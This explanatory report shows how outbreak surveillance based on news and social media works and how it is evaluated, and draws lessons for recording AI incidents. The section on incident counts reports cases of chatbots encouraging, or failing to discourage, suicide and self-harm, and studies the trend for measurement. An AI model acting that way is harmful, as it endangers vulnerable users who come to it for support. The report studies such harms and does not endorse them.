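# Detecting AI incidents from news and social media: what outbreak surveillance teaches, and which regions go unseen

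## What is event-based surveillance, and why apply it to AI incidents?

Event-based surveillance means searching news articles, social media posts and other unstructured reports for signs of disease outbreaks, then checking whether the reported events happened. Health agencies have done this since the 1990s, alongside the older method of counting confirmed cases. Collections of AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system leads to harm, now rely on similar sources. Most of their entries begin as press reports, and some newer projects search posts on the social network X. Epidemiologists have measured how soon outbreaks appear in such sources, how often the reports are wrong and which countries they miss. Almost no comparable measurements exist for AI, so the health findings are a useful, if imperfect, guide to what an AI incident record probably leaves out.

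### Two ways to watch for an outbreak

The World Health Organization's guide for national health authorities, *Early detection, assessment and response to acute public health events* (2014), gives the usual definitions of indicator-based and event-based surveillance. Indicator-based surveillance is the routine collection of structured data from known, mostly medical sources. Clinics and laboratories count cases that meet a fixed case definition, and analysts compare the counts with a baseline. Event-based surveillance collects whatever reports turn up, in any form, such as a newspaper story, a rumour or a phone call from a worried pharmacist.

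In one of WHO's examples, a health worker who reviews clinic records and formally reports a rise in suspected cholera deaths contributes to indicator-based surveillance. A community leader who mentions that several adults in the village have died of watery diarrhoea contributes to event-based surveillance, and may be describing the same outbreak. The clinic data are more trustworthy, but they often arrive late, cover a fixed list of diseases and leave out people who never reach a clinic. The community leader's report has none of those limits, but it could be wrong.

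The epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a previously unknown viral pneumonia, involved both methods. The first known case occurred on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, in China's Guangdong province, according to the chronology in *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*. On 27 November, a Canadian news-scanning system, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), picked up reports of an unusual respiratory illness there. Guangdong's health authorities announced the outbreak 75 days later, on 10 February 2003, by which time 218 cases had been detected, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*. Structured case data came later still but gave a much fuller picture. In *Epidemiologic Clues to SARS Origin in China*, Xu, He and colleagues (2004) counted 1,454 clinically confirmed cases in the province. Cases peaked in the first week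 of February, before the public announcement. The study also found that health workers made up 24% of cases, which could not have been worked out from news reports.

Accounts differ on how much the November signal achieved. Keller, Blench and colleagues (2009), some of whom built the systems they describe, credit GPHIN with informing WHO and the Canadian authorities in *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*. A later medical review, *Potential Maternal and Infant Outcomes from Coronavirus 2019-nCoV (SARS-CoV-2) Infecting Pregnant Women*, adds that the reports were in Chinese and that nobody translated them. WHO issued its global alert on 12 March 2003. If the review is right, the search worked, but the warning failed because the reports weren't translated.

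### From a mailing list to EIOS

The oldest of these systems is ProMED-mail, the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, an email list that started in 1994 with 40 subscribers. It had more than 20,000 in over 160 countries by the time Woodall and Calisher described it in *ProMED-mail* (2001). Subscribers send in media articles, official notices and their own observations, and specialists screen everything before it goes out. The list carried about seven posts a day in 2010, according to *Landscape of international event-based biosurveillance* (Hartley, Nelson and colleagues, 2010). Funding has been a persistent weakness, and since July 2023 a shortage has limited readers to the last 30 days of posts, according to *Use of ProMED as a Surveillance System*.

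GPHIN introduced automation. The Canadian government and WHO built a prototype in 1997 that searched news in English and French, and relaunched it in November 2004 as a multilingual system. By 2009 its software was processing about 4,000 articles a day, and human analysts judged the doubtful ones. HealthMap, which researchers in Boston launched in September 2006, automated more of the work. It collects reports every hour, uses text mining to identify the disease and place, and puts the results on a public map. Keller and colleagues found that 92.8% of its alerts in roughly its first year came from news media.

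WHO's platform, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), began operating in November 2017. It combines several older systems, including HealthMap, and WHO runs it with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. By the end of 2025, 120 countries and 30 organizations and networks were using it, according to WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources*. Version 2.0, officially launched in Berlin on 13 October 2025, added AI tools, new sources and a better multilingual interface. Users in Ghana profiled in the newsletter announcing the new version hoped above all that it would bring in more local sources (EIOS, 2025).

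### What happens to a report

The systems rely on software to different degrees, but all process a report in roughly the same steps: collect, filter, classify, locate, deduplicate, verify and assess. Suppose a provincial newspaper writes that 25 villagers have died of an unknown cause over the past week.

The system first collects articles. GPHIN's software ran standing search queries against commercial news aggregators every 15 minutes, so GPHIN missed newspapers outside those aggregators unless an analyst found them by hand. The system then filters out material that matches the search terms but is unrelated to an outbreak, such as WHO's example of a local football star with flu. Next, it classifies what remains by disease or syndrome and by type of report. HealthMap separates breaking news from early warnings, follow-ups, background pieces and items unrelated to disease, and displays only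 the breaking news. A report of unexplained deaths is hard to classify because it names no disease.

Locating the event means assigning it a place on the map, which in many countries is no more precise than the country itself. Deduplication merges reports of the same event, since five newspapers may carry the story of the 25 villagers. HealthMap scores how similar two reports are in text and category. In *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022) removed 9,012 duplicates from a set of 31,796 HealthMap influenza reports.

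To verify the report, someone contacts the local health authority, goes back to the newspaper or looks for an independent source. WHO calls the report a "signal" before verification and an "event" once it is verified. The last step is to assess the risk by determining what the hazard is, who is exposed, and whether the circumstances make spread likely. WHO reserves "alert" for a verified event that requires action, but many studies use it for anything a system flags.

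Surveillance can miss a real outbreak at any of these steps, and the losses compound. If each of five steps keeps 90% of real events, only 59% get through all five.

### Measuring how well it works

Evaluators need a reference standard, a trusted record of what happened, to score a detection system. For influenza, Ganser and colleagues used FluNet, WHO's weekly counts of laboratory-confirmed cases.

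Suppose a country has ten districts, which over 52 weeks makes 520 "district-weeks". In that year its laboratories confirm 20 outbreaks, each in a single district and lasting five weeks, with no overlaps. That means 100 district-weeks have an outbreak and 420 are quiet. A news-scanning system issues 50 alerts, each about a different supposed outbreak. Twelve alerts match real outbreaks, and three of those come within two weeks of the outbreak's start. The other 38 are false, and each falls in a different quiet district-week.

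| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | real outbreaks detected ÷ all real outbreaks | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |
| Timely sensitivity | real outbreaks detected within two weeks before or after their start ÷ all real outbreaks | 3 ÷ 20 = 15% |
| Positive predictive value | alerts that match a real outbreak ÷ all alerts | 12 ÷ 50 = 24% |
| Specificity | quiet periods without an alert ÷ all quiet periods | 382 ÷ 420 = 91% |

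Specificity looks high here, but it depends heavily on the unit of time the evaluator chooses. The same system, with the same 38 false alerts, scores nearly 99% if the evaluator counts days instead of weeks. WHO considers specificity usually impossible to calculate for event-based surveillance, because someone would have to collect and count all the irrelevant material that the system correctly ignored. Positive predictive value is more practical because it measures wasted work. In the example, staff investigate 38 false alerts to confirm 12 real ones. Raising sensitivity tends to lower positive predictive value, because a system that flags more reports catches more outbreaks but also wastes more staff time on false alerts.

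Sensitivity can be much higher than timely sensitivity. Across 24 countries, Ganser and colleagues detected 175 of 238 influenza outbreaks (73.5%) from the frequency of reports in HealthMap and EIOS, but only 22 (9.2%) within two weeks of onset. They tested a statistical method that looks for jumps in the number of reports, so their result is weak evidence of how well a trained analyst would do by reading them.

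The choice of reference standard matters just as much. GPHIN was the first to pick up 56% of the 578 outbreaks that WHO verified between July 1998 and August 2001. Those 578 include only outbreaks that WHO came to know about. They exclude any that no journalist, doctor or official ever reported, so the 56% is not a measure of GPHIN's sensitivity.

### What counts as an AI incident

Counting cases requires a case definition, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025.

 

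Two definitions matter most in practice because each determines what a well-known public collection includes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses one for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which software compiles from news articles. The AI Incident Database (AIID), whose human editors review submissions, uses the other.

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Four kinds of harm qualify: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance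 that could plausibly lead to such an incident.

The AIID's definition is shorter. For Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, an AI incident is an event that implicates an AI system in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. Three invented cases bring out the differences:

- A driverless taxi brakes a hand's width from a cyclist. For the AIID this near harm is an incident; for the OECD it is a hazard.
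- A customer tells a newspaper that a bank's AI refused her a loan because of her ethnicity, and the bank denies it. The AIID can record the allegation as an incident. On the OECD's wording, it is an incident only if the system really did lead to a violation of her rights.
- A researcher shows that a hospital chatbot could recommend a dangerous dose, though it has never done so to a patient. The OECD's definition of a hazard covers this. The AIID's definition of an incident does not, because nothing has happened yet.

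The AIID's founders wanted that last restriction. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, call their definition "eventy" and discuss a separate category, "issues", for material that falls short of it. According to the slides for AI Incident Database's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), they also considered the names "accident" and "failure", but dropped them because neither word covers intentional harm.

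Totals from the two collections are therefore not directly comparable. The word "alleged" also sets the AIID apart from outbreak surveillance. The AIID's editors do not rule on every factual claim, so in WHO's terms an entry may be closer to a signal that has passed triage than to a verified event.

### What a count of reports can hide

AI incident monitoring relies mostly on open sources because few companies have a duty to report incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found that, as of May 2026, AI-specific reporting duties existed only in the European Union, California and (from 2027) New York. All are narrow, and none requires the authorities to publish the reports they receive.

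That leaves AI in a position epidemiologists would recognize: a population of unknown size, exposure that is hard to measure, and patchy reporting. Outside a few fields such as vehicle crashes, there is also no authoritative count to serve as a reference standard. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three separate quantities, which can be written as a product:

**expected reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability**

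Exposure is the opportunity for harm, measured in units such as conversations with a chatbot or miles driven. Harm per unit of exposure is how often that use causes harm. Reporting probability is the chance that an incident ends up in the record, and over a long period it amounts to the record's sensitivity. The formula assumes that duplicates have been removed, so each incident yields at most one report. It works best for one type of harm at a time, because a death is much more likely to appear in a newspaper than a wrongly refused loan. The total is the sum of the results for each type.

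Take two invented countries, each with 20 AI incidents on record last year.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (uses of AI systems) | 100 million | 40 million |
| Harm per million uses | 1 | 10 |
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 400 |
| Reporting probability | 20% | 5% |
| Expected reports | 20 | 20 |

Country B has four times as much harm as Country A, and each use there is ten times as dangerous, but neither difference is visible in the record. Dividing the reports by exposure helps only a little. It gives 0.2 reports per million uses in A and 0.5 in B, a ratio of 2.5 where the true ratio is 10. The rest of the difference comes from the reporting probability, which nobody can determine from the record alone. If the chance of a report in Country B were one in a thousand, its 400 incidents a year would produce no reports at all in about two years out of three, and in those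 years it would look like the safest country in the region on a map.

Incident counts can mislead about trends in the same way. Mengesha and colleagues studied how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when people in the United States sought support about it. Matching entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025 in the AIID, and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's monitor. Those counts alone would have suggested a steep deterioration. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose much less, from 2.4 million to 4 million. Exposure, the total number of conversations on the subject, tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from roughly 60% to a third. These estimates rely on figures that OpenAI published about its own users, which the researchers extended to every other chatbot. Their simulation gave a 59% probability that exposure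 rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 32% probability that the data support no classification.

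## How reliable are news reports as a warning of outbreaks?

News reports are a fairly reliable way to learn early about outbreaks that a local authority has already confirmed, but they are much less reliable for estimating how many outbreaks there are. The number of stories also depends on the day of the week, what else is in the news and which outlets a system monitors.

### What the press does well

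A professional news story usually names its source and states where and when something happened. An editor has normally read it before publication, and a reader who doubts it can check with the person or agency it cites. *An evaluation framework for comparing epidemic intelligence systems* (Arınık, Interdonato and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Liverpool Echo story about bird flu in two captive birds of prey at a private property in Skelmersdale. One sentence in the story gives the place, date, virus and host, which is enough to look for the same event in an official record.

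During the 2009 influenza pandemic, WHO published frequent updates on which countries had confirmed cases. *Event-based internet biosurveillance* (Nelson, Yang and colleagues, 2012) compared those updates with reports from Project Argus, a Georgetown University system whose analysts read local news in roughly 40 languages, to see which was faster. Argus reported the first confirmed case before WHO did in 42 of the 64 countries compared, and on the same day in 21. WHO was first only for the Bahamas.

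The lead over WHO was usually short, most often one day. The longest, 16 days for Egypt, is doubtful because the case appeared in one report on 18 May and then not again in the monitored sources until 2 June, the day before WHO listed it. Since these were confirmed cases, the newspapers were presumably passing on official test results faster than WHO did, rather than discovering the cases themselves.

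Some kinds of story also rose and fell with the pandemic. Between October 2009 and January 2010, the weekly number of Argus alerts about sharply rising case counts correlated with WHO's counts at 0.80, and alerts about overstretched hospitals at 0.76. Alerts about vaccine failures, severe reactions and black-market sales were more numerous than either, but their correlation was only 0.02. Nelson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 for the five best categories combined, which is probably too high because they chose the five using the same data.

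Irrelevant material can far outnumber the real reports. For *Digital Biosurveillance for Zoonotic Disease Detection in Kenya*, researchers collected 1,874 records published between August 2016 and October 2020 and found only 424 distinct reports of disease occurring in the country. The rest were background articles, warnings, scientific papers and items that only shared a word with the search terms.

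### Weekends, holidays and dominant stories

Newsrooms have limited staff and space. *Quantifying the effect of media limitations on outbreak data* (Scales, Zelenev and Brownstein, 2013) measured how much those limits affect HealthMap's data. The study used HealthMap's English-language alerts about new or developing outbreaks from June 2008 to May 2011, keeping only those that curators had placed precisely on the map. The alerts came through the news aggregators Google News, where American outlets dominated, and Moreover, which had more international stories. The study analysed the two feeds separately.

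They first used regression to estimate how the daily number of alerts varied with the day of the week. Wednesday, Thursday and Friday did not differ significantly from Tuesday, but the other days did:

| Alerts compared with Tuesday | Google News | Moreover |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday | −58.3% | −39.8% |
| Sunday | −65.9% | −46.6% |
| Monday | −14.7% | −9.2% |

A Google News feed with 100 alerts on a typical Tuesday would therefore have about 42 on Saturday and 34 on Sunday. Monday was also quieter than Tuesday, which suggests that some weekend stories never ran, because stories held over from the weekend should have made Monday unusually busy. Scales and colleagues could not tell whether it was the journalists who were away or the health officials who would normally talk to them. Argus also produced far fewer reports between 24 December 2009 and 3 January 2010, in the middle of the pandemic,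 because its own analysts were on holiday.

The evidence for public holidays is weaker. In Thanksgiving week, Google News had about 35% fewer alerts than in an average week and Moreover had 42% fewer. Google News also had 27% fewer around Christmas and New Year, while Moreover's 20% drop was not statistically significant. In the week of Memorial Day, an American holiday in May, alerts fell by 37% in Moreover but did not change significantly in Google News. Most of these holidays occurred only three times in the data. The researchers also tested 16 occasions in each feed, so chance would be expected to produce about one statistically significant result per feed. The Thanksgiving drop is much more convincing than the Memorial Day one because it appears in both feeds.

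A dominant story can also push others out of the news. Scales and colleagues tested for this with time-series models, which predict each week's number of alerts from the numbers in earlier weeks. They added alerts about one prominent disease to the models to see whether a surge in those went with fewer alerts about everything else. In Google News, a 1% rise in influenza alerts was followed a week later by a 0.08% fall in alerts about other diseases. The researchers scale this up to a 4% fall for a 50% rise.

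That effect is small in an ordinary flu season but could matter more in a pandemic. If the same relationship held for very large surges, a tenfold increase in influenza stories would mean about 17% fewer alerts about other diseases. Stories about cholera, avian influenza and foodborne illness had no significant effect in either feed.

The detailed results are less clear-cut than the paper's abstract, which reports displacement by influenza in Google News only. Moreover's coefficient for the previous week's influenza alerts was also negative, and larger, at −0.20 (p = 0.04), although a positive but non-significant coefficient of 0.15 for the week before that offsets much of it. More seriously, the Moreover model failed the Ljung–Box test, which means that its errors still followed a pattern over time and its p-values are unreliable. The Moreover data are therefore poor evidence for or against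 displacement in this more international feed.

Big stories can also lead surveillance systems to record events that did not happen. Arınık and colleagues studied PADI-web, an automated French system that searches Google News for reports of animal disease. From 2020 it recorded too many bird flu events in China, which the researchers attribute to the flood of news about Covid-19 there. One headline they cite reported that the Chinese authorities had ruled out bird flu as the cause of a pneumonia outbreak.

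### Who reports first, and who repeats

Twenty news stories about an outbreak may all go back to one press release. Valentin, Boudoua and colleagues (2023) traced such stories to their sources in *Dissemination of information in event-based surveillance, a case study of Avian Influenza*. They collected the English-language reports that PADI-web and HealthMap had found between July 2018 and June 2019, and kept those that described at least one outbreak or detection of avian influenza, 337 from PADI-web and 115 from HealthMap. Two epidemiologists then followed the citations back from each report. If a poultry news site cited Reuters, and Reuters cited a national veterinary authority, the authority was the primary source, and Reuters and the news site were secondary sources that repeated it.

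Journalists were rarely the original source. National and local veterinary authorities made up about 80% of primary sources, even for outbreaks that the surveillance tools detected early, meaning before the country had officially notified the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH). Online news sites repeated the announcements. They made up 69% of the secondary sources for early detections in PADI-web and 58% in HealthMap, where social platforms supplied another 13%. For late detections, WOAH and press agencies were major relays. Most news got from the primary source to the surveillance tool within a day, for both early and late detections.

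So the early warnings came mainly from reporters who picked up a local announcement before it had gone through international channels. Such warnings are useful, but they depend on an authority that tests birds and publishes the results. Few AI incidents have an equivalent authority, which is a reason to expect less early warning from press reports about them.

Even with these authorities at work, the two tools missed a good deal. Countries reported 351 avian influenza outbreaks to WOAH over the year.

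| | PADI-web | HealthMap |
|---|---|---|
| Official outbreaks detected | 199 (57%) | 60 (17%) |
| Detected before official notification | 47 | 26 |
| Early detections as a share of all 351 | 13% | 7% |
| Events with no match in official records | 31 | 8 |

HealthMap does better when only the outbreaks each tool found are counted. It detected 43% of them early, compared with 24% for PADI-web. Valentin and colleagues suggest that HealthMap's human moderators may have kept only exceptional events, such as a first case in a new area. The events with no official match could be false alarms or real outbreaks that nobody reported internationally, and the researchers could not distinguish the two.

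The tools also found largely different events. The study's event counts imply that only 37 of 261 distinct events appeared in both, so 86% appeared in just one. (The abstract gives 90%, and a passage in the results gives 45%, which does not fit the counts.) Arınık and colleagues found a similar split in sources when they compared PADI-web with ProMED for 2019 to 2021. PADI-web's avian influenza events came from 480 news outlets and ProMED's from 189, with only 63 in common. A system's record of outbreaks therefore depends heavily on its choice of sources, even for a disease that many outlets follow closely.

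Their comparison also shows how easily a timeliness figure can mislead. Of the PADI-web events matched to an official record, PADI-web reported 49% before the official source, about twice the share in the earlier study. But software did the matching, so some of the 39 events that PADI-web appeared to report more than 30 days early may be mismatches. PADI-web was also ahead on just 209 of the 5,229 events in the official database, or 4%.

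### Which outbreaks get the most coverage

Rodde, Hammami and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling the drivers of outbreak communication in online media news*, extended the PADI-web data to ask why some outbreaks get more attention than others. They added African swine fever, which kills pigs but does not infect people. For each disease, they built a network linking each source to the outbreaks it had provided information about. The avian influenza network had 212 sources, 199 outbreaks and 969 links, and the swine fever network had 204 sources, 277 outbreaks and 1,340 links. Outbreaks had about five sources on average, though one in India had 36.

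They then fitted an exponential random graph model, a form of regression for networks that accounts for the dependence between links. Its results are odds ratios. A value of 2 means the odds of a link are twice as high as in the comparison group, with the other factors in the model held constant.

| Comparison | Avian influenza | African swine fever |
|---|---|---|
| International organisation vs online news site | 4.82 | 3.08 |
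| Press agency vs online news site | 3.17 | 4.71 |
| International vs local source | 2.99 | 8.60 |
| National vs local source | 1.95 | 5.29 |
| Specialised vs general source | 4.4 | not in final model |
| Outbreak in wild vs domestic birds | 1.67 | not in final model |
| English an official language vs not | 1.76 | not in final model |

The absolute differences are smaller than these ratios may suggest, because most sources cover very few outbreaks. In the avian influenza network, only 2.3% of possible source-outbreak pairs were linked. From that average, an odds ratio of 1.76 raises the chance of a link to about 4%.

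Coverage also varied by region. Compared with outbreaks in Africa, the odds of coverage for avian influenza were 2.6 times as high in Europe, 2.9 times in Southeast Asia and almost ten times in the Americas. These ratios describe only how heavily the press covered outbreaks it had noticed, because every outbreak in the network had at least one source. The model therefore excludes the 152 official avian influenza outbreaks that PADI-web missed. If those were concentrated in poorly covered regions, the true gap is wider.

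The effect of language is less certain. PADI-web searched only in English at the time, and a few heavily covered outbreaks in India, the United States and Malaysia may explain much of the result. For swine fever, only 4 of the 277 outbreaks were in countries where English is an official language, too few to test for an effect of language.

Rodde and colleagues counted how many outbreaks each source covered and found that international sources covered more. Valentin and colleagues traced where the news began and found that nearly 75% of the primary sources behind PADI-web's early detections were local. Most sources in the Valentin study's networks were cited only once. A team that chose its sources by how much they reported would keep WOAH and Reuters but might well drop the small outlets that reported the news first.

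It is unclear how often choosing outlets by their importance in the network would miss those that report early. Arınık and colleagues ranked outlets by both importance and timeliness, and found that the two rankings agreed closely worldwide but less well in Europe. For example, France Bleu and 20 Minutes were among PADI-web's ten timeliest outlets for European events but not among its ten most important.

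### Scoring articles and outlets

With thousands of articles arriving each day, it would help to have software judge which ones deserve attention. Syed, Arsevska and colleagues (2021), in *A data-driven score model to assess online news articles*, proposed a score for this that averages three parts:

- **Metadata:** whether the page states eight items, including its publisher, title, language and date.
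- **Content:** ratings from 1 to 3 for accessibility, relevance, accuracy, clarity, timeliness and the outlet's reputation.
- **Outbreak terms:** the share of the names, places, dates and numbers in the text that concern the place, time, virus or affected animals, with extra weight for those in the title.

The researchers tested the score on 75 articles: 25 about avian influenza outbreaks, 25 with general information about the disease and 25 unrelated to health. With a cut-off of 0.72, the score flagged 24 of the 25 outbreak articles but also about 15 of the others, a precision of 62%. Precision rose to 93% when general articles about avian influenza also counted as relevant, though the score then missed about a quarter of the relevant articles. Since the researchers set the cut-off using the same 75 articles, the score would probably do worse on new ones.

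The score measures a report's relevance and presentation, and has very little to do with whether it is true. To rate "accuracy", the software looks for outbreak-related keywords and a number of cases but doesn't compare either with an independent record, so a well-formatted false report could score highly. Reputation comes closest to measuring trustworthiness, but the difference between the best and worst rating changes the final score by less than 0.04. Giving reputation more weight would put small local outlets at a disadvantage, because the ranking it uses favors popular sources.

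The same group later trained a machine-learning model to separate relevant from irrelevant articles using only metadata, and reported that it was highly effective on two datasets (*A metadata approach to classify domain-specific documents for Event-based Surveillance Systems*, 2023). The group's 2025 paper, *Data quality assessment approaches for event-based surveillance systems* (Syed, Arsevska and colleagues), combined the two article-level methods and added one for whole outlets. Software identifies each outlet's type and the area it covers, then classifies the outlet so that a surveillance team can decide which ones to read first. The researchers say this outlet-level method needs further work. Any such method also has to treat everything an outlet publishes as about equally good, although the same newspaper may print a careful report from its own region and a garbled agency story from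 abroad.

Valentin and colleagues suggest extracting the source that each article cites. An article that cites a local veterinary authority but does not mention WOAH may contain official news that has not yet reached the international level, and the system could send an alert for such articles. Their results make this look promising, but they have not tested it.

### What earlier evaluations left out

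*A Review of Evaluations of Electronic Event-Based Biosurveillance Systems* (Gajewski, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) found 20 peer-reviewed evaluations of global systems that use public internet sources. The evaluations covered 11 systems, including ProMED, GPHIN, HealthMap and Argus. The review checked each evaluation against 17 attributes drawn from American guidelines for evaluating health surveillance, and found that only ten assessed even one attribute quantitatively.

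The evaluators concentrated on the systems' likely strengths. They assessed timeliness for 10 of the 11 systems, but data quality and validity, where news-based systems are more likely to struggle, for only 4. They looked at cost for 2 systems and at stability, meaning whether a system keeps running reliably, for none. Gajewski and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell from this literature which systems or approaches were most useful.

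Nine evaluations addressed usefulness, either by citing outbreaks that a system had detected first or by asking users what they thought of it. None identified a public health decision, action or outcome that resulted from an alert. The avian influenza studies have since added much better evidence on sources and timing, but they didn't examine whether alerts led to decisions either. Researchers have therefore largely not measured how much illness or death an earlier news alert prevents.

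## What did social media add to outbreak detection, and at what cost in noise?

Social media posts have sometimes signaled an outbreak before official reports did, but there is little evidence that they appear more than a day ahead of the news. Automated searches of posts also raise many false alarms. In the most detailed test, only 3% of alerts led to a verified event. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Twitter, now called X, which ended free searches by outside software in 2023.

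### How epitweetr works

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), an EU agency, looks for outbreaks on social media every day. ECDC says that until 2020 its staff mainly read posts from selected experts and organisations on Twitter and Facebook. *Epitweetr* (Espinosa, Wijermans and colleagues, 2022) reports that about a third of the signals ECDC detected in those years came from social media. Health authorities often post about small areas that the press barely covers.

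In October 2020 ECDC released epitweetr, a free program that searches public tweets by keyword instead of following a fixed list of accounts. It queries Twitter's API, which lets software request posts. During the evaluation it covered 70 topics, mostly infectious diseases.

The program then works out which place each tweet is about. A machine-learning model picks out words that could be place names, and a search engine looks them up in GeoNames, a large database of places. Each match gets a score, and the program ignores matches that score below a threshold users set. Epitweetr also records where the author seems to be but relies mainly on the place in the text, since somebody in Madrid may well be tweeting about an outbreak in Congo.

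Next, it counts the tweets on each topic in each country, leaving out retweets and quoted tweets. It compares the latest count with those of the previous days (seven by default) and raises an alert if the count is higher than expected. Earlier spikes get less weight, so that one busy day doesn't hide the next. If a country usually has three or four tweets a day about measles, a day with fifteen would probably trigger an alert, whether the tweets were about sick children or a television drama. Staff receive an email with the topic, region, number of tweets, most frequent words and share of tweets from trusted users.

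### How it compared with reading tweets by hand

ECDC tested its own tool, epitweetr, in live use from 19 October to 30 November 2020. It raised 11,313 alerts, about 365 per working day. Staff dismissed 96% of them from the email alone. They investigated the other 448, which the study calls signals, and verified 334 as events. The positive predictive value was therefore 3.0% for all alerts and 74.6% for signals. The 3.0% may be slightly too low, because nobody checked whether the 10,865 dismissed alerts included real events. Of the 49 signals that consisted of a single tweet, 24 turned out to be events.

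Over the same weeks, experts also monitored Twitter by hand:

| | Reading by hand | Epitweetr |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | 273 | 448 |
| Verified events | 269 | 334 |
| Positive predictive value | 97.9% | 74.6% |
| Share of all signals from either method | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| Share of all verified events from either method | 59% | 74% |

Espinosa and colleagues report the fourth row as sensitivity, but their measure favors epitweetr. They had no complete list of outbreaks, so they used all 570 signals that the two methods raised as the reference standard, including the false ones. A method that raises more false signals therefore scores higher. The last row, calculated from the study's counts, uses only the 454 verified events, and the gap shrinks from 31 percentage points to about 14. Neither row accounts for outbreaks that both methods missed. Experts reading by hand also found more Covid-19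 events than epitweetr did, because its search terms were too general for such a heavily discussed disease.

Epitweetr was faster by a median of 48.6 hours, but that result is based on 16 distinct events, ten of them about Covid-19. Before duplicates were removed, the two methods had 149 events in common, but a single hantavirus case could count as three events, one each for Argentina, South America and the Americas. The researchers also used the time when staff validated each event, which depends partly on when someone checked it. Since both methods used Twitter, the test cannot show whether tweets were ahead of the news.

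Geolocation was the weakest part. When two experts located 1,200 tweets by hand, epitweetr had the right country for only 30.1%. The program counts tweets by country, so misplaced tweets can hide a real spike or create a false one elsewhere. Many mistakes had simple causes. For instance, the program did not connect the American president with the United States, and it could mistake the word "real" for Ciudad Real, a city in Spain. The researchers estimated that recognising well-known places correctly would have raised accuracy to 52.4%, and ECDC released a version with improved geolocation in 2021.

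### Were tweets earlier than the news?

Chunara and two co-authors (2012) looked back at the first 100 days of Haiti's cholera epidemic, which began in October 2010. They compared the health ministry's daily case counts with 188,819 tweets containing the word "cholera" and 4,697 HealthMap alerts, and found that these informal data were available up to two weeks earlier than official data. *Using Social Media for Actionable Disease Surveillance and Outbreak Management*, a 2015 review by Charles-Smith, Reynolds and colleagues, describes this as detecting changes up to two weeks earlier, which is easy to misread because the finding was about when the data were available.

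Tweets and news reports matched the case counts best with a delay of one day, so people were writing about cholera just after the cases occurred. These posts and reports were still available up to two weeks before the official figures, because the ministry could take that long to publish them. The news was also ahead of Twitter. HealthMap had three alerts about deaths from diarrhoea and suspected cholera on 20 October, the day before the first tweets about the outbreak.

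Tweets also tracked the epidemic well only at the beginning. Their correlation with cases, allowing for the one-day delay, was 0.86 in the first two weeks but 0.25 over the full 100 days, and neither tweets nor news reflected a third peak in December. Even the early data exaggerated how fast cholera was spreading. Chunara's team estimated the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, from each source. For the first phase, tweets and news gave values from 1.5 to 6.9, depending on the assumed time between infections, while the official data gave 1.3 to 3.7.

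The German *E. coli* outbreak of 2011 allows a direct comparison between social media and news-based systems. *Epidemic Intelligence for the Crowd, by the Crowd* (Diaz-Aviles, Stewart and colleagues, 2012) applied five standard detection methods to the daily number of tweets mentioning EHEC, the German abbreviation for this type of *E. coli*. All five raised an alarm on 20 May.

| Date | What happened |
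|---|---|
| 19 May | Hamburg's health agency asks Germany's public health institute to help investigate three severe cases |
| 20 May | Five tweets set off the Twitter alarm |
| 21 May | MedISys, the European Commission's health news monitor, finds a story in *Die Welt* |
| 22 May | German authorities notify the EU's early warning system |
| 23 May | ProMED, HealthMap, GPHIN and Argus cover the outbreak |

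This is the clearest case of Twitter picking up an outbreak before the news, but it was only one day ahead of MedISys, and the authorities were already investigating. The tweets could have alerted other countries, but Hamburg would have learned nothing new from them. They mentioned the disease by name, so someone had presumably diagnosed it already.

It is also hard to know how well the method would work in practice. The researchers collected tweets as they appeared but seem to have run the detection methods afterwards, on an outbreak they knew had happened. They tracked more than 500 diseases and symptoms but do not report how many false alarms such a low threshold would have raised for the others.

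A study of avian influenza, *The Assessment of Twitter's Potential for Outbreak Detection* (Yousefinaghani, Dara and colleagues, 2019), covers many more outbreaks. The researchers collected English-language tweets from July 2017 and looked back through about 15 months of daily counts for unusual spikes in each of 21 countries. The spikes matched 43 of the 58 immediate outbreak notifications to the World Organisation for Animal Health (74%). Another 23 spikes matched no notification, so about 65% of the alarms were correct. In 18 cases the spike came before the official report, by 1 to 15 days. The longest leads are puzzling, because the researchers counted a spike as a match only if it fell within a 10-day window around the report.

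The study left out countries with very few tweets and countries with no outbreak to report. Any spike in a country without an outbreak would have been a false alarm, so the true precision is probably lower. Small outbreaks also drew few tweets. The median was one tweet for outbreaks with losses of up to 5,000 birds, compared with 20 for those with losses above 50,000.

Yousefinaghani and colleagues compared tweets with official reports but not with news. The early tweets may just have passed on announcements by veterinary authorities, as most early news about the disease did.

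Most studies in this field looked back at known outbreaks. Charles-Smith and colleagues found 33 studies of social media for disease surveillance and outbreak management published up to February 2013. Twitter was the main source in 27, and none tested whether using social media changed the response to an outbreak. *When Infodemic Meets Epidemic*, a 2025 review of 242 papers by Asaad, Khaouja and colleagues, still found a large gap between retrospective analysis and use in prospective studies.

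### Jokes, reposts and missing places

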